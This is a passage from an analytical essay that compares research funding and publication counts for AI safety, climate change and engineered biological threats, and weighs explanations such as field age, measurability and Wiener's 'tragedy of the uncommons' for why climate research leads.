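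The figure for 2026 also overstates what researchers will spend that year. It includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and probably $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Spread evenly, these come to about $35 million and $23 million a year. The largest grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization that will presumably take several years to spend it. The figure also depends on what counts as safety research, because much of Epoch's work measures how capable AI systems are and how they affect the economy, which not everyone would include.

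Projections in this field can go out of date within months. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI grants might not increase dramatically that year, because it wanted to help create new organizations that could use more money later. By September it was on course to nearly triple them. It says it is moving fast mainly because it thinks AI may transform society within a few years and because it wants organizations to be ready for an expected wave of new donations. It says staff time is now the main limit on its work.

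The digest gives figures for other funders, some of them very rough:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Its own projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Growth over half a year, doubled |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of its planned range |
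| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | A guess |
| Five smaller funds | $19 million | $30 million | Plans and guesses; no figure for two of the funds |
| Total | about $505 million | about $1.5 billion | |

Longview mostly advises other donors, so some of the money it directs may also appear in another row. Its figures may also include its grants on nuclear weapons. The total for 2026 could easily be wrong by several hundred million dollars, but a large increase over 2025 seems fairly certain because Coefficient accounts for most of it.

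### The OpenAI Foundation and other new donors

The table leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025, the foundation had about $167 billion in assets, nearly all in OpenAI shares or rights to them. It had started that year with about $14 million on hand, and over the year it gave $41 million to more than 200 organizations.

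The OpenAI Foundation's grants have grown since then. In March, the foundation pledged $1 billion, as Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. TMTPost reported in a Chinese news item, *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, that by December the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million. These sums cover every cause the foundation supports, including medical research.

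The part that concerns AI safety is much smaller. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" program, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants across four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and "AI model safety". Only the last is AI safety research in the narrow sense, and even it includes other work. The foundation describes it as independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

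Zaremba doesn't say how the $130 million divides among the four areas. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, but there's no reason to expect one. On October 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's essay as the latest news on the program. The digest of funders includes a forecast that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. That figure seems to be extrapolated from the whole program and is probably far too high for model safety alone.

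Much more money could follow, as Zaremba writes that the foundation plans to put $25 billion into AI resilience and medical research "in the years ahead". Most of this money is in OpenAI stock, so the amount available for studying the dangers of AI will depend partly on how well OpenAI does.

People who have become rich by working at AI companies or investing in them may also give a lot. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy, but has said nobody knows how much money will arrive or when. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, more than double the year before. That sum covers all causes, and Coefficient doesn't say how much came from fortunes made in AI.

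### Governments

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for a taskforce on advanced AI. That is about as much as the overview's total for the entire field that year. The taskforce, which later became the UK AI Security Institute, was also responsible for international coordination and advice on regulation, so not all of the money was for research. The government later announced another £8.5 million in grants for research on making society more resilient to AI risks.

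The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. OpenAI has contributed to the project and describes its backers as a coalition of government, academia, philanthropy and industry. Anyone who adds up spending by source could therefore count the same grant twice, as British government money and as company money.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, $10 million each year. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it, so a quarter of the federal program's money was private. In 2022, the British research councils announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, but that also covers uses of AI in health, farming, defense and the creative industries. Responsible and trustworthy AI is one of the topics, and the councils didn't announce a set share for it.

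The overview covered only these two countries. The European Union presumably funds some of this research through its general science programs, but there doesn't seem to be a separate figure for the EU or for China, so a worldwide total for 2026 would be a guess.

### What the companies spend

None of the leading AI companies appears to publish a budget for safety research. Zaremba says that AI companies are investing "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no number. Outsiders have to work from the number of staff:

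$$\text{annual cost} \approx \text{safety staff} \times \text{gross salary} \times 2$$

The overview used this method for four companies. It guessed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had 5 to 20 safety staff, Anthropic 10 to 40, and Conjecture, a smaller company, 5 to 15. It doubled salaries to cover office space, benefits, computing and other costs, after finding from tax returns that MIRI's total spending was 1.6 times its wage bill and Redwood Research's was 3.3 times. It estimated that the four companies together spent $32 million a year on safety research, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

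This was a reasonable guess at the time, though probably too low. Conjecture and the three larger companies build or train their own models, and the author expected the large companies to spend far more on computing than a nonprofit. An experiment on a frontier model can require a lot of hardware even if only two or three people run it. The estimate is also several years old, and Anthropic had only 164 employees when the author made it.

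Even with an updated staff count, it would be unclear which work to include. Research on human feedback, for example, has a commercial purpose as well as a safety one. Engineers who build filters to block dangerous requests are doing safety work, but it may not be research. Depending on what they counted, two managers at the same company could probably defend estimates of its safety research budget that differed by a factor of ten.

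Company announcements don't settle this, because companies often use "safety" or "security" to describe other kinds of spending. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reported that OpenAI would provide $1 billion in subsidized access to its security tools, plus training and technical support, to organizations such as water utilities and community banks. This could prevent harm, but the money is mostly a discount on OpenAI's own products, and none of it is clearly for research.

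Company funding for outside researchers is much smaller and easier to see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million, set up in 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. OpenAI announced a separate $10 million in grants for technical safety research the same year.

The missing company figures could greatly change the estimate of total funding. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss as $10.9 billion. Its costs, excluding stock-based pay, were therefore about $21 billion, or $84 billion a year at that rate. If OpenAI spent 1 percent of this on safety research, that would be $840 million a year, not far below what Coefficient expects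 to commit in 2026. Nobody outside the company knows the actual share.

### How many people do the research

Counts of researchers have many of the same problems. At the end of 2016, the Centre for Effective Altruism found seven research fellows at MIRI, the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at Google DeepMind, and perhaps one or two at OpenAI and Google's other AI laboratory. That makes about a dozen people at the places with the largest technical teams. The company figures came from conversations and hiring news, and the count leaves out university researchers with small grants.

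The overview's figures for the four companies add up to between 25 and 95 people in about 2023. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that there were 620 full-time technical researchers by adding up staff at safety organizations. These three numbers aren't directly comparable because each covers a different set of employers, but the field probably grew from a few dozen people to several hundred in less than a decade.

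Training programs help explain how the field grew so fast. In 2019, Coefficient Giving first funded, with a $250,000 grant, a student project that became MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. MATS started with a group of five fellows and now takes several groups a year of around 100 people each. It reports that over 80 percent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety or security, though some of them might have entered the field anyway.

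Estimating spending from headcounts, or headcounts from spending, is especially unreliable for AI safety research. At the rate of $100,000 per worker that 80,000 Hours uses to compare problems, 620 researchers would cost $62 million a year. At the $400,000 to $600,000 the overview assumed for staff at the largest companies, they would cost between $250 million and $370 million. Using the lower rate therefore makes AI safety look far more neglected than it looks from its budgets.

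### Two ratios of 10,000 to 1

Writers who want to show how little money AI safety receives often compare it with something much larger. An answer on the Effective Altruism Forum takes the $140 million that Open Philanthropy had given for work on risks from advanced AI since it began, sets it against climate-related financing of about $500 billion a year, and says that the second is around 10,000 times higher. The arithmetic is wrong:

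$$\frac{500{,}000{,}000{,}000}{140{,}000{,}000} \approx 3{,}600$$

The comparison also divides a yearly amount by a total for several years, which makes the ratio too low. If AI safety received about $40 million a year, as 80,000 Hours estimated for 2019, the ratio would be 12,500, so the answer's ratio is close to a defensible one, but only by accident.

But the number holds only as a comparison between AI safety grants and climate finance, most of which isn't research. If we replace climate finance with the $2.7 billion that American agencies reported for research on global change in fiscal year 2020, the ratio drops from 12,500 to about 67. Including other countries' climate research would raise it, but probably not to anywhere near 10,000. The answer's author also points out that most of the $140 million went to OpenAI, which had only a small safety team, and to a policy center in Washington.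 Removing those grants would raise the ratio again.

People also often say that the world spends 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. One way to test this is to multiply each estimate of safety spending by 10,000 and ask whether anyone could have spent the result:

| Year | Safety spending | Capability spending needed for 10,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | $17.5 billion |
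| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | $105 billion |
| 2023 | about $120 million | $1.2 trillion |
| 2025, grants only | about $505 million | $5 trillion |
| 2026, grants only | about $1.5 billion | $15 trillion |

The ratio might have been roughly right in 2014, if "capability" included most of the world's investment in AI, but it is impossible by 2026. At OpenAI's third-quarter rate of spending, $15 trillion would pay for nearly 180 companies of its size. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company will spend $45 billion more in cash than it takes in over the year.

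A more realistic ratio for 2026 is probably in the hundreds. If all other developers together spend five times as much as OpenAI, which is only a guess, the industry's costs would be about $500 billion a year, or roughly 330 times the expected grants for safety. Counting the cost of running chatbots for paying customers, which isn't research, makes this ratio too high, as does leaving out the companies' own safety teams. Counting all of the 2026 grants makes it too low, because recipients will spread some of them over several years and part of the money isn't for research.

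The 10,000 to 1 figure could still be correct under a very narrow definition of safety research. With $500 billion on the other side of the ratio, safety research would have to total only $50 million. Coefficient, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave more than three times that for technical AI safety in 2025, so the definition would have to exclude most of what Coefficient considers technical safety work.

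## The three risks counted side by side

The counts of papers on climate change, AI safety and biological threats come from different teams, databases and years, so the ratios between them reflect differences in method as well as in research effort. One study avoids part of this problem by running a single search for all the risks. AI is the largest topic in its results, and climate change is a close second.

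### One search for every risk

In July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where OpenAlex had it, the full text. The search returned 3,437 documents.

The team then grouped the documents by what they cite, on the assumption that two papers with similar reference lists are probably about similar things. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents also cite it:

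$$\text{link between } A \text{ and } B = \sum_{r \text{ cited by both}} \frac{1}{n_r}$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of documents in the collection that cite reference $r$. Suppose two papers share two references, one that 200 documents cite and one that four cite. The first adds 0.005 to the link and the second adds 0.25. Without this adjustment, a famous work such as Bostrom's 2002 paper would link papers that have little else in common.

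The team set aside about half of the documents because they had no real connection to the main group. It also removed weakly linked documents and very small groups, then used software to sort the rest into clusters. After reading titles and abstracts, the team dropped eight clusters that most members considered irrelevant, such as ones where the "existential risk" was a patient's illness. It later dropped three more that had very few relevant documents. This left 1,105 documents, about a third of the original results, in ten clusters. Three of the clusters cover AI, climate change and pandemics. The others include the field's founding texts, governance, food security and emerging biotechnology.

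Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to over 150 in 2023, an average of about 23 percent a year. That is more than twice the growth rate Khojasteh and colleagues found for climate research, though it started from a tiny base.

AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's documents, or just under 40 out of 150, and documents in nearly all the other clusters discuss it to some extent. The number for climate change must be slightly lower. Climate change doesn't have its usual lead here because the search leaves out nearly all climate research. Even the narrowest climate count includes more than 14,000 papers a year, so a cluster of this size would contain fewer than 3 in 1,000 of them.

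### A search for a vocabulary

Jehn and colleagues searched for work that uses the field's own terms, and they say that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger. Whether a paper uses the terms depends partly on when its field began. Researchers have studied nuclear war since 1945, long before anyone wrote about "existential risk" in this sense, and nuclear war doesn't form a cluster in their review. But a study they cite of documents in the United Nations digital library found that 69 percent of the mentions of existential hazards there concerned nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues suggest that dangers discussed mostly in the last two decades, like AI, are more likely to be connected to the new vocabulary.

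Climate research also predates the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. According to the review, its climate cluster mainly reflects how specialists in catastrophe see climate change, with much less on climate scientists' own views of catastrophe. The work it lists as missing includes the Stern Review of 2006, which discusses human extinction when choosing how much weight to give the future, and a well-known 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change by the economist Martin Weitzman.

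The search also misses a lot of AI research, including technical work that appears only on sites such as the AI Alignment Forum. So we can't use the review to work out how much more AI research than climate research there is on the same dangers. It does show that people who use these terms give more attention to AI than to climate change.

The problem is worse for pandemics, because most papers in the pandemics cluster use "existential risk" as a general description of how dangerous pandemics are, and only some use it in Bostrom's sense. Engineered pathogens are not among the five themes the review finds there, which are the history of pandemics, how people perceive risk, COVID-19, diseases that spread from animals, and AI in public health.

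These clusters can't provide a usable count of research on engineered pandemics, because work on engineered pathogens is scattered across other parts of the collection. Some papers on biological risk are in a cluster on transhumanism, the idea of using technology to overcome human limits. The biotechnology cluster covers synthetic biology, but several of its papers are more about possible futures for the technology than about catastrophe. Three papers from 2017 on "global catastrophic biological risk", probably the closest match to the subject, were in the half of the collection that the software couldn't connect. They turned up only when that half was searched by hand.

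The number of new documents in the review fell in 2020, although science as a whole published no less than usual. Every cluster shrank or stayed level except pandemics, which grew. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers studying other catastrophes switched to COVID-19, either in their publications or in work outside academia, and cite a similar shift in the life sciences. This seems plausible, but most papers in the pandemics cluster use the language of catastrophe loosely, so some of the increase probably came from people who had never studied global catastrophes and used strong language during a frightening year. With so few documents a year, the overall dip could also be partly chance.

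Jehn and colleagues decided which clusters were relevant, so their positions may have affected some of these results. They include staff at CSER and at ALLFED, an organization that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. Both are among the few institutions that produce much of this literature, and the review recommends more research on topics other than AI. However, the ranking doesn't depend much on their judgment, since nobody would have excluded the AI or climate clusters.

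### Is extreme warming understudied?

A climate paper can be about a catastrophe without mentioning existential risk, for example by studying what happens at very high temperatures. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that there is too little of this research as well. They define extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more above preindustrial levels by 2100, and call the possibility of climate change leading to worldwide societal collapse or human extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". They say the closest attempts to study this possibility directly have been popular science books.

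Part of their evidence comes from counting temperatures. Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, extracted the text of the IPCC's fifth assessment and its special reports up to 2020 and counted how often each temperature appeared. They compared the results with published estimates of how likely each amount of warming would be at a given concentration of carbon dioxide. These are the results for 700 parts per million, a level that many emissions scenarios exceed by 2100:

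| Warming | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of temperature mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C or more | about two thirds | just over 10% |
| 6 °C or more | 10% | under 1% |

More than half of all the mentions were of 1.5 °C. High temperatures get even less coverage than the table suggests, because many of the mentions aren't about global warming. For example, one report mentions 8 °C three times, but one of those mentions refers to local warming in the Arctic and another to the best temperature for salmon.

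The size of the mismatch depends a lot on the assumptions. Governments had asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C, which mentions that temperature constantly. Without that report, the mentions roughly match the probabilities at 550 parts per million, which the study says is where stated climate policies would lead. The probabilities also come from a 2015 book. In a forum discussion of *Betting on the best case*, its authors accepted that newer estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide have a narrower range, but replied that the average had barely changed, so there was still too little research on higher temperatures. This defends the result for 3 °C better than the one for 6 °C, which depends on the extreme end of the range.

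*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, a later paper by the same group (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues), covers all six IPCC assessments. It found roughly equal coverage of warming above and below 2 °C in the first four. The fifth moved toward lower temperatures, and in the sixth only 14 percent of mentions were of temperatures above 2 °C. This time, leaving out the special report made little difference, reducing the share for 1.5 °C from 49 to 45 percent. The paper cites an estimate that the world was on course for 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100, so most of the mentions were of temperatures below the expected range.

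### Counting scenarios instead

Critics think these studies counted the wrong thing, because climate scientists often identify a possible future by its emissions scenario rather than its temperature. The highest of the IPCC's main scenarios, RCP8.5, implies about 4.3 °C of warming, so a study of how it would affect wheat is a study of extreme warming even if no temperature appears in it. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, report that RCP8.5 and its newer equivalent make up roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts, and a similar proportion in the underlying literature. They also consider those scenarios implausible now, and worry that more attention to them would crowd out research on more likely futures.

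A commenter on the forum version of the second temperature study made the same objection, adding that the IPCC mentions 1.5 and 2 °C so often because those are the Paris Agreement targets. The lead author replied that mentions of RCP8.5, the highest scenario, had risen by only about 10 percent between the fifth and sixth assessments, while mentions of temperatures had changed much more. His reply seems to support the objection. If the IPCC used the highest scenario at least as much as before, the drop in mentions of high temperatures probably reflects how the reports discuss policy goals more than what scientists study. Another commenter suggested checking how many of the low temperatures appear near terms like "Paris Agreement", which would be a good test. The author said he would look into it when he found time.

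Kemp and his coauthors answered the critics with a different argument. In Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, they say that a scenario describes only human emissions and that using a high one doesn't amount to studying a catastrophe. A catastrophe could also come from an unexpectedly strong response by the climate, from severe impacts, from fragile societies or from bad decisions by governments. They illustrate this with five such layers, each with a 99 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome:

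$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049$$

The chance of at least one catastrophic outcome is then about 5 percent. The 99 percent is only an illustration, and the paper acknowledges that the layers aren't independent. But the example explains why, according to the paper, a catastrophe could happen even at moderate levels of warming. Counting temperatures or scenarios would miss that possibility.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of research. There seems to be plenty of work on what high warming would do to particular crops, species or coastlines. *Climate Endgame* cites a study of the four largest maize-growing regions, in which the yearly chance of losing more than 10 percent of production rises from 7 percent at 2 °C to 86 percent at 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues find too little research on what would follow, such as whether food shortages, migration and conflict could combine to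 bring down governments in many countries at once. The small climate cluster in the 2025 review is consistent with that shortage.

However, most of the evidence that such research is scarce comes from one circle of authors. Luke Kemp of CSER coauthored both temperature studies, *Climate Endgame* and the 2025 review. His critics also rely on their own work, a scenario count that two of them had published earlier.

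Later exchanges haven't produced a better count. In *Reply to Kelman* and a separate reply to Ruhl and Craig, Kemp, Xu and colleagues agree with their correspondents that catastrophic climate scenarios are neglected. In the second reply, they also describe the IPCC as slow and prone to lowest-common-denominator conclusions, though they think few other bodies are as credible. A more recent review by Bickerstaff, which appears in Skeptical Science's *New Research for Week #20 2026* (2026), argues that people already talk too much about climate change as imminent devastation, and that this hinders action. The review is about how people frame the problem, so it can be right even if researchers rarely study how a catastrophe would unfold.

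### Yearly counts

The table below puts the main paper counts on a yearly basis. Some are for a single year and others are averages.

| Subject | What the team counted | Years | Papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, selective count | Titles, plus specialist journals (Khojasteh and colleagues) | recent years, to 2024 | over 14,000 |
| Climate change, broad count | Many terms in titles, abstracts and keywords (Callaghan and colleagues) | 2018 | over 40,000 |
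| AI safety, narrow definition | Three conferences | 2025 | 744 |
| AI safety, narrow definition | Ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | 2025 | 1,282 |
| AI safety, broad definition | English-language literature (ETO) | average, 2019–2024 | about 9,300 |
| Deliberate biological threats | Two groups of terms together (Mulakoli and colleagues) | average, 1997–2025 | about 42 |
| All global catastrophic and existential risks | Documents using either term (Jehn and colleagues) | 2023 | over 150 |

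Climate change is ahead of AI safety on both the more selective counts and the broad ones. Dividing the selective climate count by each of the conference counts gives:

$$\frac{14{,}000}{1{,}282} \approx 11 \qquad\qquad \frac{14{,}000}{744} \approx 19$$

The broad counts are much closer:

$$\frac{40{,}000}{9{,}300} \approx 4$$

There are about 11 or 19 climate papers for every AI safety paper in the first comparison, and about 4 in the second. Comparing a broad count with a selective one gives a much wider range of ratios. The broad climate count is about 54 times the number of safety papers at three conferences, while the selective climate count is only 1.5 times ETO's figure for AI safety.

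Even the better-matched pairs don't match well. The selective climate count covers journals in every field and all kinds of climate research, while the conference counts leave out journals and use a narrow definition of safety. Both differences exaggerate climate change's lead.

AI safety research is also growing so fast that a ratio from a few years ago is almost useless as a description of the present. In 2020 the ten conferences published 34 safety papers, while the selective climate count was about 9,600 a year, a ratio of roughly 280 to 1. In 2024 they published 580, and the ratio was about 24 to 1. The figure of 11 to 1 is for 2025 and assumes that climate output that year was about the same as in the years before.

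For the broad counts, the mismatch in years has the opposite effect, because the climate figure is for 2018 and the safety figure is an average over later years. If the broad climate literature kept growing by 10.3 percent a year, the rate Khojasteh and colleagues found in their own count, it would have reached about 56,000 papers a year by the middle of ETO's period. The ratio of climate to safety papers would then be about 6 to 1.

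Deliberate biological threats are far behind both:

$$\frac{14{,}000}{42} \approx 330$$

Fewer papers on biological threats have appeared since 2017 (28 to 41 a year), which raises the ratio to about 340 to 500 climate papers for each biological one. AI safety had fewer papers than biological threats in 2020, by the ten-conference count, but now has about 30 times as many.

These biological ratios are the least reliable because the search was so strict. For engineered pandemics to have as many papers as AI safety had at three conferences in 2025, the search would need to have missed about 94 percent of the relevant papers, which isn't impossible. But it also picked up work on weapons that can't cause a pandemic, so a complete count of research on engineered pandemics might not be much higher than 42 a year.

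A broad count for pandemics would put them ahead of climate change. The COVID-19 literature alone grew by at least 100,000 papers a year at first, more than double the broad climate count for 2018, though very little of it was about engineered pathogens.

Comparing the three risks by money also gives a different result from comparing them by papers. If research makes up between a tenth and a quarter of American biodefense spending on the broad definition, it comes to between $2.7 billion and $6.8 billion in 2026. That is about the same as the $4.2 billion that American agencies reported for research on global change in fiscal year 2023. AI safety is last by this measure, with about $500 million from philanthropists in 2025, not counting companies and governments. Biological research looks much larger by money than by papers mainly because the budgets include work on natural diseases, while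 the paper count required words like "bioterrorism".

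## Why climate change receives more research

Possible explanations for climate change's lead can be checked against research on other dangers. If the lead comes from the age of the field, other old subjects should have large literatures too. If people study only the dangers they have lived through, asteroid searches should receive no funding, but they do. No study seems to test the explanations against one another, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing a few cases, and several explanations could be right at once.

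### An older field

A field that starts early has longer to train researchers, who then train others and set up institutes and journals. The IPCC was founded in 1988, and the United States passed its law on climate research in 1990. Beard and Torres, in their history of existential risk studies, say the field emerged only in the last two decades.

If age explained everything, AI safety would be following the same path as climate research, some decades behind. At the average growth rate Khojasteh and colleagues found, climate research would have needed this long to grow from the size of AI safety in 2025 (at ten conferences) to its own recent size:

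$$\frac{\ln(14{,}000 / 1{,}282)}{\ln(1.103)} \approx 24 \text{ years}$$

So AI safety research is now about as large as climate research was around 2000, but it got there much faster. The number of safety papers at those conferences grew 38-fold in five years, which would take about 37 years at the rate climate research grew.

This explanation fits biological weapons less well. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, 16 years before the IPCC was founded, yet research on deliberate biological threats is the smallest of the three literatures and has shrunk since 2004.

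Jehn and colleagues point out that researchers have studied nuclear war for about as long as human-caused warming, and that nuclear war could also be an enormous catastrophe. Yet it forms no cluster of its own in their review, while climate change forms the second largest. Evidently, a long history of research doesn't guarantee a subject a large place in the literature on catastrophe.

This test is weaker than it looks, because most authors who write about nuclear war don't need the terms the review searched for. A better test would compare the total number of papers on nuclear war with the number on climate change. The biological case is better evidence that age alone isn't enough to produce a lot of research, because the literature itself is small.

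### Something to measure

Climate change is already happening, so scientists collect new measurements of temperature, ice and sea level every year. They can check a forecast from 1990 against the decades since, or compare this year's harvest with last year's. Nobody can make such comparisons for an engineered pandemic or for the loss of control of a highly capable AI system, because neither has happened.

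Research on each risk mostly concentrates on the parts that people can observe now, as we would expect if being observable attracts research. Climate scientists have written a lot about crops and forests, but much less about whether several disasters at once could bring down governments. Biodefense money goes mainly to natural diseases. In AI, Silva and Oduro found that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, such as scores on a standard test, and 38 percent analyze the inside of a model.

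The difference in how safely researchers can observe each threat also helps explain why AI safety research has overtaken work on biological threats. A graduate student can prompt a chatbot to produce unsafe responses, measure how often it does so and publish the result with little risk to anyone. Observing an engineered pandemic pathogen would require a biologist to make one first, which is dangerous.

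However, the climate is measurable partly because governments had earlier paid for satellites and ocean buoys, often for weather forecasting or defense. Measurements attract researchers, who then ask for better instruments, so it's hard to say how much of climate change's lead in research originally came from measurability.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, an American legal scholar, offered a more general account in 2016. It starts from the tragedy of the commons, in which many people each have a reason to use up something they share, such as a fishery. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, an abstract of a lecture he gave, explains that societies can overcome such tragedies by learning from experience. With a catastrophe that is both rare and global, they don't get that chance. Wiener calls this the tragedy of the uncommons and names three causes, which Jehn and colleagues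 summarize:

- The unavailability heuristic: people notice a risk less if they have never experienced it.
- Mass numbing: an enormous number of deaths moves people less than the detailed story of one.
- Under-deterrence: legal penalties don't work, because there may be no courts left to impose them.

Ordinary climate change is a commons problem. Many countries and companies emit greenhouse gases, the damage grows gradually, and people can learn as they go. An engineered pandemic, a loss of control over AI and the most extreme kinds of warming would be uncommons problems. Wiener's account therefore predicts that climate change will get more attention than engineered pandemics or AI, and that researchers will neglect its worst outcomes. Kemp and colleagues complain of this neglect in *Climate Endgame*.

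Only the unavailability heuristic clearly favors climate change, though. Mass numbing should affect all three risks, because any of them could kill millions of people. It might favor climate change a little, since floods and fires provide stories about individual victims, but COVID-19 provided even more. Under-deterrence mainly affects how carefully people behave. It could reduce research indirectly, because a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to study how its products might cause harm, but a catastrophe that destroyed the courts would never lead to a lawsuit. This would apply to AI and biotechnology companies, but also to oil companies if warming were severe enough.

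Wiener also says that the public worries more than experts about risks it has experienced and less than experts about rare catastrophes. If so, we would expect the money for studying rare catastrophes to come from a few convinced people rather than from public budgets. This fits AI safety, where philanthropists supplied most of the early funding, but it fits biodefense poorly.

### What the experiments found

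Yudkowsky (2008) discusses some of the same topics in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, using experiments from psychology. Yudkowsky cofounded MIRI and wrote the chapter for a book that Bostrom coedited.

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called availability. Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people thought accidents killed as many Americans as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up study, errors of this kind correlated strongly with the selective coverage of deaths in two newspapers (0.85 and 0.89).

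Many people refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidizes it heavily. Kates suggested in 1962 that people who live on flood plains treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Dams and levees can make this mistake worse by preventing the small floods that would remind people of the danger. Yudkowsky concludes that people don't extrapolate from small hazards to large ones, and that they probably underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened.

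The chapter also describes experiments on scope neglect, which is close to what Wiener calls mass numbing. Carson and Mitchell asked people what they would pay to remove a risk from drinking water. When the number of deaths rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 a year per 1,000 people, the average offer rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. A proportional offer would have been about $2,300. Baron and Greene found that multiplying the number of lives saved by ten had no effect.

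Yudkowsky's last topic is the bystander effect. Latané and Darley let smoke into a room and recorded how often someone left to report it:

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 75% |
| Three people who didn't know about the experiment | 38% |
| One such person with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

The usual explanation for the bystander effect is that each person hopes someone else will act and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks something similar could happen with existential risks. People who ask why nobody is doing more about a danger may be waiting for others to react.

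These experiments are good evidence that people misjudge rare and very large harms, but weaker evidence about research budgets. Most of the subjects were students or members of the public rather than officials with a month to decide and a panel of advisers. Yudkowsky also cites studies of experts, but those are about overconfidence, not ignoring rare events. In one, seven geotechnical engineers estimated the height at which an embankment would fail, and none of their ranges included the correct height. Scope neglect and the bystander effect, like mass numbing, should apply to all three risks.

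He also warns readers against using this research to win arguments. He says the way to show that someone is wrong about a risk is to find the factual error, because "no amount of psychologizing" can settle a technical question. The same warning applies to treating a low level of research as proof of bias. A small number of papers could mean that funders are ignoring a real danger because they have never seen it happen, or that they looked at the arguments and found them weak.

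In another model, people neglect a threat without making any mistake in reasoning. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022), an economics paper, describes people who each contribute to a shared harm and an expert who cares only about everyone's welfare but can't prove that a forecast is true. Presumably people expect the expert to exaggerate, because an alarming forecast would persuade them to do less of what causes the harm. Colo shows that when there are many contributors, or when the damage is not very severe, people ignore the expert and rely on their existing beliefs.

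This could explain why governments do too little about a danger that scientists have described well. But it doesn't explain the research gap, because greenhouse gas emissions have more contributors than almost any other shared harm, and climate change still has the most papers.

### Money after disasters, and the case of asteroids

One version of the same idea is that funding follows shocks, in what Lewis calls a cycle of panic and neglect. The 2004 peak in bioterrorism papers, after the anthrax letters, and the rush of work on COVID-19 both fit this well.

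Such money also tends to go toward preventing the same event from happening again. Yudkowsky gives the example of the American aviation authority banning box cutters from planes after the September 11 attacks. In biodefense, the anthrax letters led to a lot of work on anthrax, which can't cause a pandemic.

The literature on climate change has grown in every period since 1990 without depending on any one disaster, so shocks explain little of its growth. They do help explain why biological research fell behind. A field that grows ten percent a year for three decades becomes about 17 times as large, while a field that grows suddenly and then shrinks can end up not much larger than before.

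Asteroid defense shows that people will also spend money on a danger without a recent catastrophe. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 meters across within 15 years. NASA missed the deadline and is now building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to finish the job. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) and from Kiraly (2026), in *You just saved NASA's budget*:

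| | FY2024 | FY2026, White House request | FY2026, approved by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO Surveyor | 256 | 266 | 300 |
| All planetary defense | 297 | 304 | – |
| All planetary science | 2,764 | 1,891 | 2,541 |
| Earth science | – | 1,033 | 2,153 |

The White House wanted to cut planetary science by about a third but requested $304 million for planetary defense, a slight increase. That is about 60 percent of what philanthropists gave to AI safety worldwide in 2025. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reports that a congressional committee proposed another $284 million for the telescope for fiscal year 2027.

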